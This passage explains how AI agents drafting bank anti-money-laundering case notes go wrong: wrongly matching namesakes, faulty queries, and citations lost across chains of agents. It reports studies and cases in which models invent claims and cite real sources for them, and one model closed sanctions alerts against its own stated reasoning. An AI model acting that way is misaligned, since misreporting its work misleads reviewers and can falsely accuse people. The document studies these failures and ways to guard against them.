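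Ordinary code calculates the findings. It looks for at least three cash deposits on the same day, each at least $9,000 but below $10,000. It then looks for a wire later that day for at least 90 percent of their total. The agent calls a tool that runs this code and copies the transaction identifiers and figures into fixed fields.

A validator then reruns the calculation and compares its results with the agent's. The set of cited transactions, the count, the total and the wire must match exactly, and the ratio must be within 0.1 percentage points. The validator also checks that the identifiers exist in the case and that the agent called all the required tools.

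OpenAI tests the validator with deliberately seeded errors. In one, the cash total is changed to $50,000 while the citations still point to the three real deposits. Every citation is valid, but the validator rejects the finding because the recalculated total is $28,500. It also rejects a citation to a transaction that doesn't exist and an assessment for which the calculation tool never ran. By default, the notebook runs without a model and uses a prepared assessment, so it shows that the checks work on these examples but not how often a real agent would fail them.

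The tool and the validator use the same function, so the validator finds copying errors but can't find a fault in the function. For example, the notebook's transaction format has no field for a payment's status, so a reversed deposit would count both times. A bank should also store unrounded results. Company A's wire is 89.7 percent of its cash, which the note rounds to 90, but the function would treat it as below the 90 percent limit.

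The validator doesn't read the free text in the assessment either. OpenAI instructs the model not to introduce other amounts in its explanations, but no code enforces this.

After a person approves the analysis, a second agent drafts the SAR narrative and a separate list of claims with transaction identifiers. The code checks that the required tools returned output, that the case number is right, that every cited identifier exists, and that the disclaimer mentions human review. It does not compare amounts, so the $50,000 that the first validator rejected could reappear in the narrative, cited to a real deposit, and pass. OpenAI leaves it to a qualified reviewer to confirm that each claim in the narrative has support.

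The weaker check therefore applies to the only text that leaves the bank. OpenAI presents the notebook as a learning aid, not a production system. With little extra code, a bank could close much of this gap by comparing every number in the draft with the approved findings and the source transactions, and blocking the draft if any number matches neither.

### When the model writes the query

OpenAI's developers wrote the calculation for Northstar in advance, but an agent that directs its own investigation often has to write new queries. Recalculating a figure won't catch an error in the query. For example, rerunning the query without the status line still returns $140,800.

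Researchers measure this skill with collections of questions, databases and reference queries. A generated query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference. On BIRD, a widely used test with 95 databases, *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a system that answered 76.4 percent of the test questions correctly. The system generates nine candidate queries for each question and selects one by vote. Removing the vote lowered accuracy from 74.5 to 72.0 percent on a separate set of BIRD questions.

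These figures date from March 2026, so the strongest current models may do better. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) also cites audits that found substantial errors in the BIRD benchmark's annotations, so some answers marked wrong may be right. Even so, an error rate near one in four would be far too high for a figure in a SAR.

A bank's data warehouse is also likely to be harder to query than BIRD's databases. Spider 2.0 contains 632 problems from real business workflows, with very wide tables and several dialects of SQL. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 17.0 percent of them, compared with 73.0 percent on BIRD and 91.2 percent on the original Spider test. That model dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Newer figures are hard to compare, and *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (August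 2026) left Spider 2.0 out of its results because the systems it catalogued had not reported comparable success rates.

These tests also don't separately score whether a query follows an organisation's own rules. *GROUND* (2026) lists what the standard tests leave out, including approved definitions of measures and required filters. Suppose a required filter excludes reversed deposits. If the test database contains none, a query that omits the filter returns the same result as the reference and counts as correct.

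A second model could review the query, but models aren't dependable at that either. Kwok and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models recognised about 75 percent of faulty queries and were much worse at identifying the fault.

For common figures, such as the cash a customer deposited in a month, the bank can have its data team write and test the query once. The agent then supplies only the account and the dates. It may still pick the wrong ones, but a reviewer can check them far more easily than twenty lines of SQL. The note should mark any figure that comes from a query the agent wrote itself.

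For those figures, the software can look for a check that doesn't depend on the query. An account's opening balance plus everything paid in, minus everything paid out, should equal its closing balance. If the software adds up all of A's March transactions with the agent's filters and the reversed deposit is still among them, the sum will be off by $9,200. Duplicates and multiplied rows also make the sum wrong. This method won't detect a cheque that the query counted as cash, because the cheque changes the balance by the same amount either way.

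## Checking that a record belongs to the right person or company

Claim (5a) of the invented note reports the newspaper article accurately, but claim (5b) is false because the convicted John Smith is the plumber in Leeds, not Company B's director. The journalist was not writing about Company B and had no reason to distinguish the two men. The identity link therefore needs evidence from two records, one about the director and one about the convicted man, and its strength depends on the details that the records share.

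The note contains other identity links that are easier to miss. The payment record for the wire names the recipient as "Company B" and gives an account number, but probably no company number. B's address and director in claims (2b) and (4) come from the Companies House entry for a company of that name, so both claims depend on that company owning the account. If the money went to a business with a similar name, both claims are about the wrong company. An invoice that shows both the account number and the company number would be good evidence for the link.

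### How much a shared name proves

Suppose that 200 people share the director's name and that the convicted man is equally likely to be any of them. (The figures in this example are invented.) Based on the name alone, the probability that he is the director is 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent.

Now suppose that the two men's birth years also match. If people with this name are spread evenly over 60 birth years, each of the other 199 has a 1 in 60 chance of sharing the director's birth year by coincidence. The probability that the convicted man is the director becomes:

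```
1 / (1 + 199 × chance of a coincidental match)
```

| What matches | Chance of coincidence | Other namesakes expected to match | Probability of the same man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Name and birth year | 1 in 60 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Name, birth month and year | 1 in 720 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Name and full birth date | About 1 in 21,900 | 0.01 | 99% |

Even with a matching birth month and year, more than one in five such notes would accuse the wrong man. Newspapers are also more likely to print an age than a birth date. Software can use the director's birth month and year to calculate his age when the article appeared. A matching age provides about as much evidence as a matching birth year, so the probability that the article is about the director is 23 percent.

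The result depends on when the namesakes were born, because first names go in and out of fashion. If half of the 200 were born in the same decade as the director, the chance that a namesake shares the director's birth year by coincidence rises to 1 in 20, and the probability that the link is correct falls from 23 percent to 9 percent. A bank will rarely know the exact number of namesakes, but a rough estimate is enough to tell a link with a 1 percent probability of being correct from one with an 80 percent probability.

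The way the agent found the article also matters, because it searched for the name together with words such as "fraud" and so would have found any of the 200 who had been in trouble. If one person in 500 has a fraud conviction that was reported in the newspapers, about 33 percent of innocent directors with a name this common would have at least one such person among their 199 namesakes, and an agent checking those directors could find an article like this one.

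### Combining several details

Two records often agree on some details and differ on others. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published what became the standard method for combining such details. It uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records are about the same person. It is below 1 because records contain errors and people move house. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records are about different people. These give two weights:

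```
weight if the field agrees   =  log2( m / u )
weight if the field differs  =  log2( (1 - m) / (1 - u) )
```

Each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong together, and each point lost halves them. With invented values for m and u, the weights for John Smith could be:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 98% | 1 in 60 | +5.88 | −5.62 |
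| Birth month | 98% | 1 in 12 | +3.56 | −5.52 |
| City | 70% | 5% | +3.81 | −1.66 |

The shared name gives starting odds of 1 to 199, or −7.64 points. If the birth year and month both agree, the total is −7.64 + 5.88 + 3.56 = 1.80, which again corresponds to a probability of 78 percent. If one man lives in Leeds and the other in London, the total drops to 0.14 and the probability to 52 percent. If the names agree but the birth years differ, the probability is about 1 in 10,000.

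Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. Pairs above the higher one are links and pairs below the lower one are non-links. Pairs in between are possible links, which a person has to review. A missing detail, such as an age that an article doesn't give, counts neither for nor against a link.

The weights can be added only if the fields are independent. A matching city and a matching postcode give largely the same information, so counting both exaggerates the evidence. A father and son with the same name may also share an address and a family business, in which case only the birth date separates them.

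### TransUnion, Wolf River Electric and Ashley MacIsaac

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife tried to buy a car. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest credit bureaus in the United States. The report included an alert that Ramirez's name matched a name on OFAC's sanctions list, and the salesman refused to sell him the car.

According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020) to its Supreme Court petition, TransUnion's supplier compared only first and last names with the list. The report named two sanctioned men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. It also gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976, so anyone who compared the dates could have ruled out both men. For tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion required at least one identifier besides the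 name. TransUnion could not show that any of its sanctions alerts had been correct.

After losing an earlier lawsuit over such alerts, TransUnion decided in November 2010 to call them "potential matches" instead of "matches". It used the new wording in a letter to Ramirez, but this was still misleading because details in TransUnion's own records had already ruled out the match.

A jury awarded Ramirez and 8,184 other consumers about $60 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed 5–4, holding that only people who had suffered concrete harm could claim damages, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. This excluded more than three quarters of the group, who had not shown that anyone else received their reports. The parties then settled for $9 million, and Law360's *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* records a federal judge's final approval in December 2022.

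Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results. The company alleges that an Overview and Google's autocomplete falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it (Minnesota Lawyer, *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims*, 2025). According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, the attorney general had sued other companies, which financed solar installations. Wolf River filed the case in state court in March 2025, and the case later moved to federal court. TechHelp's article, written after a German ruling of June 2026, still describes the claims as allegations.

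Unlike TransUnion's error, this one apparently did not involve a shared name. *Large Libel Models*, a legal blog post reposted by Libertarian Guide, reports that the complaint alleges none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. If so, a reader could have found the mistake by opening the links. In TransUnion's case, a reader who looked up Ramirez on the sanctions list would have found his first and last name there.

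The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports his allegation that an AI Overview described him as a convicted sex offender and listed offences including sexual assault and luring a child online. A First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert, but later apologised. Gadget Review, a consumer technology site, states that Google's system had confused him with a convicted man with the same last name. MacIsaac ended the lawsuit on 29 July 2026 without a public explanation, and no court tested his claims.

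A court in Munich found that a Google AI Overview had accused the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond of dubious business practices. The overview had confused them with other companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. Google argued that users could check the sources through the links, but Richard Connor of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle reports that the court rejected this defence because readers could understand the summary as a complete statement by itself. Google said it would appeal. A case note is a different kind of document, but the ruling suggests that links to sources may not excuse a false accusation by a bank either.

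### Spellings, name order and former names

A search has to find a possible match before anyone can compare the two records. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, tested such searches on the British and EU sanctions lists. Huyut created 1,200 artificial customers from people on the lists and changed their names in ways a Turkish bank might encounter. One search used fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are. A second added embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from each name so that software can compare names across alphabets.

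| Customer's name, compared with the list | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings as well |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the main name or an alias | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order, or a part left out | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a name in Cyrillic | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |

A name's spelling can change between languages, as when Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish. Fuzzy matching missed almost a third of these names. An analyst or agent can't assess a match that the search never finds, so the record of a search with no results lists the spellings tried.

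Rules that help a search find people can be too weak to identify them. Ignoring word order helps because Chinese and Hungarian names put the family name first. Ignoring missing parts helps because many Spanish speakers have two surnames and use only the first abroad. But the second surnames, Aguirre and Rivera, could have helped distinguish the two sanctioned men from Sergio Ramirez. The agent should search with the shorter name and then compare the full names.

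Matching a record to a company by a former name requires knowing when the company used that name. For example, if Company A traded as Acorn Trading until 2018 and another business then adopted the name, a 2020 article about Acorn Trading concerns the other business, while a 2015 article probably concerns Company A.

Language models can also judge the same pair of names differently when the script changes. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. They asked several small models whether the two names in each pair belonged to the same person. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the pairs in the Latin alphabet but only 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. It rejected over 98 percent of pairs that named different people. Gemma-2-2b,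 by contrast, accepted 92 percent of the true pairs in Devanagari but also about 75 percent of the false ones.

Much of Qwen's problem was its threshold for answering yes or no. Adding one constant to its internal score raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs in Devanagari from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. These models are much smaller than those in commercial agents, so the percentages won't apply to those agents, but the result is still a reason to test an agent on both kinds of pairs in every script that the bank's customers use.

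### Company numbers, legal entity identifiers and birth dates

A company number is much better evidence of a company's identity than a name. Companies House gives each company a number that stays the same when the company changes its name or address, and it also publishes the company's previous names. The number identifies a company only within one register, so the evidence item should store the country with it.

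A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code used internationally to identify companies. A free public database lists each company's official name, address and local registration number under its LEI. Many small companies have no LEI, so the lack of one means little.

People are harder to identify. For a director, Companies House publishes the name, nationality, country of residence, correspondence address, appointment date, and month and year of birth. It normally keeps the day of birth and home address off the public register, although documents filed before October 2015 can still show the full birth date. With the register alone, the John Smith example therefore reaches 78 percent at best, and only if the other record also gives his month and year of birth. The bank has its own customers' full birth dates from their identity documents, but B's director is not a customer.

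Companies House also lists a director's other appointments. One person can have several lists if companies registered him with slightly different details, so a short list does not prove that he runs only one company.

Companies in the same group often have almost the same name. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, built a test from the registration records of US government suppliers, in which each supplier reports its ultimate parent. In 55 percent of the test's true pairs, the subsidiary and parent had the same name apart from capitals, spaces and punctuation. The two companies are still separate legal entities, with their own accounts and debts. If a court fined the parent, a case note that attributes the fine to the subsidiary is wrong.

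Other corporate groups include companies whose names share no distinctive word, such as HEICO Corp and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace LLC. The strongest of five matching methods found every true pair with identical names, 49.9 percent of those that shared a distinctive word, and 4.2 percent of those that shared none. Most pairs that shared none never reached the matching step, because seven search methods together proposed only 6.8 percent of them as candidates.

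An agent can't deduce from names that one company owns another, so it has to look up the ownership in a filing or register and cite that source. Sources can disagree. Gupta compared two official channels for the same US registration data and found 248 companies for which both listed a separate parent. In 18.5 percent of these, the parents were substantially different, sometimes because the company had changed hands between the two snapshots. The note should give the date of the ownership record, as it should for a directorship.

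### How well language models match records

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test for sanctions data. It uses 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. The database's analysts had already decided which pairs matched. OpenSanctions' own rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false matches. The best language model tested, GPT-4o, scored 99.0 percent.

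These scores are high partly because more than three quarters of the pairs match. A program that answered "same" every time would score 87 percent, so F1 is a poor measure of false matches. The error rates that Smith and colleagues publish can be used to calculate how often each matcher wrongly joined records about different people, companies or other subjects. The rule-based matcher joined about 62 percent of these pairs. OpenSanctions sets it to catch every potential match because analysts review the results. GPT-4o wrongly joined about 4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 about 3 percent, but Claude missed about 8 percent of true matches, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o.

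Matching names can mislead. Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood. They have different national identity numbers and different fathers, but the rule-based matcher gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

Smith and colleagues told each model to look for conflicts, not to treat missing details as evidence of difference, and to answer "same" unless it found proof otherwise. Those instructions make sense when 77 percent of the pairs match, but they would be dangerous in a news search. For John Smith, the starting probability of a match is 0.5 percent. A short article about a John Smith's conviction might contain no detail that conflicts with the director's entry, and a model with these instructions would treat the two men as the same person. A bank should make "unresolved" the default for news about people with common names.

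Huyut tested the next step in sanctions screening, when an analyst decides whether to close an alert. A written policy allowed this only if the customer's birth date conflicted with every date on the list or the name was really different. Small differences, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts. Three openly available models applied the policy, as did a simple rule that closed an alert only when the dates conflicted.

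The models cleared more innocent customers than the rule did. Of 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, the rule sent 298 for further investigation, while the models sent between 7 and 206. The rule could not distinguish a different surname from a variant spelling, so it sent on every customer who had a similar name and the same birth date as a listed person.

But the models also cleared people who were on the list. In the planned analysis, they appeared about as safe as the rule, but Huyut then discovered that 21 test customers had the wrong birth dates. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and the models missed between 17 and 24 of 1,097 listed people. One model treated small date differences as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Another's misses were mostly names with typing errors or a different word order, which it treated as belonging to other people. In 17 of its 24 misses,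 the third correctly assessed the name and date as compatible but closed the alert anyway, so an analyst who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

Huyut suggested that ordinary software compare the dates and the model be used only to judge names, but did not test this combination. The same division would suit case notes, since comparing birth dates or company numbers takes no judgement.

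News searches have been tested less. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that searches the web for a person, reads the top ten results and calculates a risk score from 0 to 1. To check identity, the agent asks a model how confident it is that a document "describes a person named [NAME]". The article about the plumber would get the highest confidence score, because it does describe a person named John Smith.

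The agent gave sanctioned people average scores between 0.73 and 0.86 and prominent computer scientists scores below 0.03. These scores show that it can separate two very different groups, but they do not measure how often it confuses people who share a name. A search for a leading researcher mostly returns pages about that researcher, but most bank customers have little online presence, so a search for one of them is more likely to find somebody else. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the system may confuse namesakes.

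### How one false match spreads

Suppose that the agent combines B's director and the convicted plumber into one profile, P-03, and then uses the profile for the rest of its investigation:

| Later claim, citing P-03 | Where the information came from |
|---|---|
| B's director has a conviction for VAT fraud. | The article about the plumber |
| He lives in Leeds. | The same article |
| He also owns a heating company. | A register search using the Leeds address |
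| Company A sent the equivalent of 90% of its cash deposits to a company run by a convicted fraudster. | The article, B's register entry and claim (3) |

All four claims are false, yet the profile exists and contains every detail in them about the man, so citation validity and evidence support would both be 100 percent. The last claim is the most likely to reach the SAR because it makes an unusual payment appear connected with crime.

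A false match also makes further false matches easier. If the profile contains two birth years, one for each man, a new record can match either. The heating company adds an address and perhaps a business partner, which give the agent more search terms. If the next investigator finds P-03 in the closed case, the error can spread to other customers who paid B.

Some systems join related records automatically. When an OpenSanctions analyst decides that two records describe the same politician, the database also joins the matching records of the offices that person held. These automatic merges account for 254,242 of the pairs in Smith and colleagues' collection, or about a third. They save work, but they also spread any mistake the analyst makes to the connected records.

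To prevent this, the agent should cite the original register entry and article, and list the identity link as a separate item. It can still show the investigator a combined profile, as long as the underlying records stay separate.

### Recording an identity link

For claim (5b), the agent could store the following comparison as item L-02:

| Detail | B's director (Companies House) | Convicted man (2019 article) | Result |
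|---|---|---|---|
| Name | John Smith | John Smith | Agrees, but about 200 people share it |
| Birth | February 1972 | Aged 47 in June 2019 | Compatible |
| Place | Correspondence address in London | Leeds | Differs, but people move |
| Full birth date | Not published | Not given | Missing |
| Company | Company B | None named | Missing |

The agent should record conflicts and missing details as carefully as agreements. A model justifying a match can easily list the same name and age and leave out Leeds. With the invented weights from earlier, this comparison gives a probability of about 9 percent.

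Ordinary software should then set the status by fixed rules. A link is confirmed if a unique identifier, such as a company or passport number, matches. The bank may also accept a full birth date with a sufficiently rare name. A clear conflict in a reliable identifier rules the link out. Everything else is a possible match, including a small date difference that could be a typing error. If the model recommends a different status from the rules, the software should stop the note. This check would have caught the third model in Huyut's test.

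The bank should not use a model's confidence score for its own answer, such as "90 percent", as the probability that the record matches. Chernakov and colleagues describe turning such scores into reliable probabilities as an open problem. If the note includes a number, it should also give the assumptions behind it, such as the estimate of 200 namesakes. Otherwise, the status and the list of details are enough.

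While the link remains unresolved, the note could read: "A 2019 newspaper report describes the VAT fraud conviction of a John Smith of Leeds, then aged 47. B's director has the same name and was the same age. This is a possible match, and no other detail connects the director to the conviction." Another agent that summarises the note or drafts the SAR has to keep the words "possible match", and no later claim should treat the conviction as the director's.

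A possible match should also lead to another enquiry. Suppose the bank obtains a court document giving the convicted man's birth date as 12 September 1971. He and the director were both 47 in June 2019, but their birth dates are five months apart. The software changes L-02 from "possible match" to "ruled out" and keeps the old version with the date and reason for the change.

If the agent had confirmed the link by mistake, the bank would need to undo it. Because the two records are still separate, the software would only have to mark L-02 as invalid and find every claim that depends on it, including claims in other cases. An investigator would then review those claims, and the bank could file an amended report for any SAR that included one. OpenSanctions similarly logs each analyst's decision so that someone can revisit it when new evidence arrives. If the bank had merged the two men into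 a single record, it would first have to work out which address, birth date and company belonged to whom.

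## Keeping citations correct across many sources and several agents

A long investigation can produce more material than one model handles well, so developers often divide the work among several agents, as Genpact's product and Co-Investigator AI do. Typically, one agent summarises the records, another combines the summaries, and a third writes the note. Each agent can make mistakes when it rewrites the claims or copies the citations.

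The false accusation against Company B's director could arise this way. E-007 is the payment record for the wire, E-014 is the Companies House entry and E-016 is the 2019 newspaper report:

| Agent | Text it passes on | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | "A John Smith directs B." "A 2019 report describes the VAT fraud conviction of a John Smith of Leeds." | E-014 on the first sentence, E-016 on the second |
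| Combining | "B's director, John Smith, has a conviction for VAT fraud." | E-014, E-016 |
| Writing | "Company A wired $118,000 to a company run by a convicted fraudster." | E-007 |

The summarising agent made no mistake, but the combining agent left out Leeds and treated the two men as one. The writing agent then cited only the payment record, which contains nothing about a director or a conviction. A reviewer who opens the record will find a real payment of the right amount to the right company. The writing agent could not have caught the false match, because it never received the newspaper report.

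### How claims change in a chain of agents

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measured how much claims change when five small models work in sequence, each summarising the previous model's text without new evidence. The test used claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. With five different models, 31 percent of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. Another 29 percent had gained details, 21 percent contradicted the original, and the rest had lost some or all of their content. When the same model did all five steps, 63 percent kept their meaning.

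Cao and Dou then had each model receive and return a structured record of the claim and its source, evidence, support status and history. With these records, 96 percent of claims kept their meaning in the mixed chain and 97 percent in the single-model chains. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the source information, since giving the claim its own field may encourage a model to copy it. Rewriting a single claim is also much easier than condensing a case file.

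The models did not always return the record intact. Mistral 7B, which came fourth in the mixed chain, returned everything correctly in only 64.6 percent of cases. A bank can avoid this loss by having ordinary software, instead of the models, pass the source fields from one agent to the next.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Reviewers usually check a report by comparing its sentences with the original sources, which shows that a sentence is wrong but not which agent made the mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each agent's output with the material that agent received.

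For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) first copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports it. It then removes the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. Finally, it keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites and checks again. The step at which support fails determines the type of error:

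| Error | What the agent did | Example in a case note |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its inputs do not fully support | It adds that B's director went to prison. |
| Uncited input reliance | Relied on a passage that had no citation | It repeats another agent's unsourced remark that A and B share an address. |
| Uncited output | Had a cited passage but dropped the citation | It reports the wire without E-007. |
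| Insufficient citations | Cited only some of the sources it needed | It cites E-007 for both the wire and the directorship. |

This test assumes that the inputs are correct, so an agent passes if it accurately repeats a claim that another agent made up. To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues start with a faulty sentence in the final report and test the agent that wrote it. If that agent passes, they follow the supporting passages back to the agents that produced them and repeat the test.

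The study applied the method to MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q on 20 research questions. The three were the highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a public test of research agents. To check the judge, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, with two people labelling each sentence and a third settling disagreements. The judge's label matched theirs exactly in 76 percent of cases, so its percentages are approximate. The study excluded tables, which is a significant gap for banks because case notes often present transactions in them.

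### Where the three systems lost support

All three systems have searchers that retrieve web pages and copy or summarise them. Researchers write cited notes from this material, and an orchestrator produces the final report. In MS-Agent, a separate reporter drafts the chapters first. Hirsch and colleagues found these error rates in samples of each agent's work:

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
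|---|---|---|---|
| Copying snippets word for word | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summarising one page | Not used | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising several search results | 62.0% | Not used | Not used |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | Not used | 61.6% | Not used |
| Producing the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Copying passages and summarising single pages were much safer than combining sources. The contrast between AI-Q's snippets and its research notes is somewhat exaggerated, because a note can fail in all four ways but a snippet can fail only by losing necessary context. AI-Q also used a small open model for its notes and the much stronger GPT-5.2 for the final report. Hirsch and colleagues did not test the same system with different models, so they could not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

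Of the sentences in the final reports that needed a citation, 58.7 percent of AI-Q's had citations that supported them, compared with 28.5 percent of MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent of TrajectoryKit's. A sentence failed this measure if its citation was missing or inadequate.

The tracing method attributed 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, even though it made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher agents. One reason may be that the trace starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that fails. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. About 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95 percent of final-report errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator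 often attached a precise invented statistic to a real source.

One invented claim in AI-Q passed through the whole chain. The search tool summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would share tracking data with civilian users, a commitment that appeared in none of the pages. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached the URLs of two real articles. The orchestrator then reworded it and cited three. In another case, a researcher agent invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, complete with commands. The orchestrator condensed it into a general statement that still cited Google's official documentation and, without the commands, was harder to recognise as false.

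*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also identifies errors carried from one step to the next as a cause of failure. It tested six research agents on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to provoke false statements, and none was reliable throughout.

### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets from the pages the researchers cited, instead of the researchers' notes. The other instructed the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

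| Version | Sentences with supporting citations | Citations relevant to their sentence | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change increased the share of sentences with supporting citations by about five percentage points without noticeably affecting quality. The standard errors on those shares were three to four points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger. About 30 percent of sentences still lacked adequate citations after either change, and Hirsch and colleagues did not test the two together.

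The instruction mainly reduced sentences with no citation, which fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors. Incomplete citations and reliance on uncited material then made up a larger share of the remaining errors. A bank that measured only citation coverage would therefore overestimate the improvement.

### Support falls as the agent makes more tool calls

A single agent can also lose track of its sources if it collects too many. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on questions that required searching the live web. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Links worked more than 94 percent of the time for 12 of the 14 models. But for the 11 leading commercial models, the cited pages supported the claims much less often, from 39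 percent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
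| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper gives the average fall as 42 percent, but this figure is in percentage points. Support fell by 61.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6, or 79 and 28 percent of their starting values. At every setting, more than 92 percent of the links worked and a similar share led to relevant pages, so a check that only confirmed that each source existed and was on topic would have missed the decline.

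The support rates may be too low. A model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements. However, in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) later found that eight such judges wrongly rejected 18 to 47 percent of good citations in a deliberately difficult test. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the source may not have been meant to support. The relevance judge saw only 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues do not specify whether the support judge had the same limit. If it did, it would have missed any evidence further down the page.

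These problems affect every row of the table, so they do not readily explain the whole decline. But longer investigations probably produced longer reports, and the experiment does not separate the effect of gathering more evidence from the effect of writing more. The paper also does not report how many citations there were at each setting. An agent limited to two calls probably cites few sources, which would make the starting percentages unreliable.

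Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they may not cite better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77 percent in the main comparison, and its successor scored only 54. Bank records also differ from web pages, because a payment row is short and a query returns only matching rows. A bank can run the same closed cases through its own agent with limits of, say, 10, 30 and 100 calls and compare the evidence support at each limit.

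*APTInvestBench* (2026) comes closer to a bank's work because its agents investigate computer intrusions by querying security logs. It examines attacker actions that the agents could fully document with complete logs but did not when they had fewer logs. For 27.3 percent of these actions, agents with records from individual computers only still retrieved complete evidence but cited only part of it. When the logs followed a tiered retention policy, this happened for 55.6 percent. The equivalent in a case note would be retrieving all fourteen of A's deposits and citing three. Searching again would not help, because the uncited records are already in the case.

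### Passing evidence items between agents

These results suggest that agents should pass on stored evidence items instead of summaries. For claim (5a), the searching agent could pass on this record:

```
{
  "claim": "A 2019 newspaper report says that a court
            convicted a John Smith of VAT fraud.",
  "evidence": ["E-016"],
  "passage": "John Smith, 47, of Leeds, was convicted of VAT fraud.",
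  "identity_link": {"id": "L-02", "status": "possible match"}
}
```

The agent writes the claim and selects the passage. Software copies the passage from the evidence store and the status from L-02, the stored comparison of the two men. The writing agent then works from the newspaper's words, including "of Leeds". It can still omit "of Leeds", but the software can require the words "possible match" in any sentence that cites E-016 in connection with B's director.

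Identifiers should lead to original records, not to another agent's work. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited internal notes with labels such as "Note: 02e74b", which readers could not open. Software can replace such a label with the note's sources, but somebody then has to compare those sources with the final sentence, because a source that supported part of the note may not support the sentence a later agent took from it.

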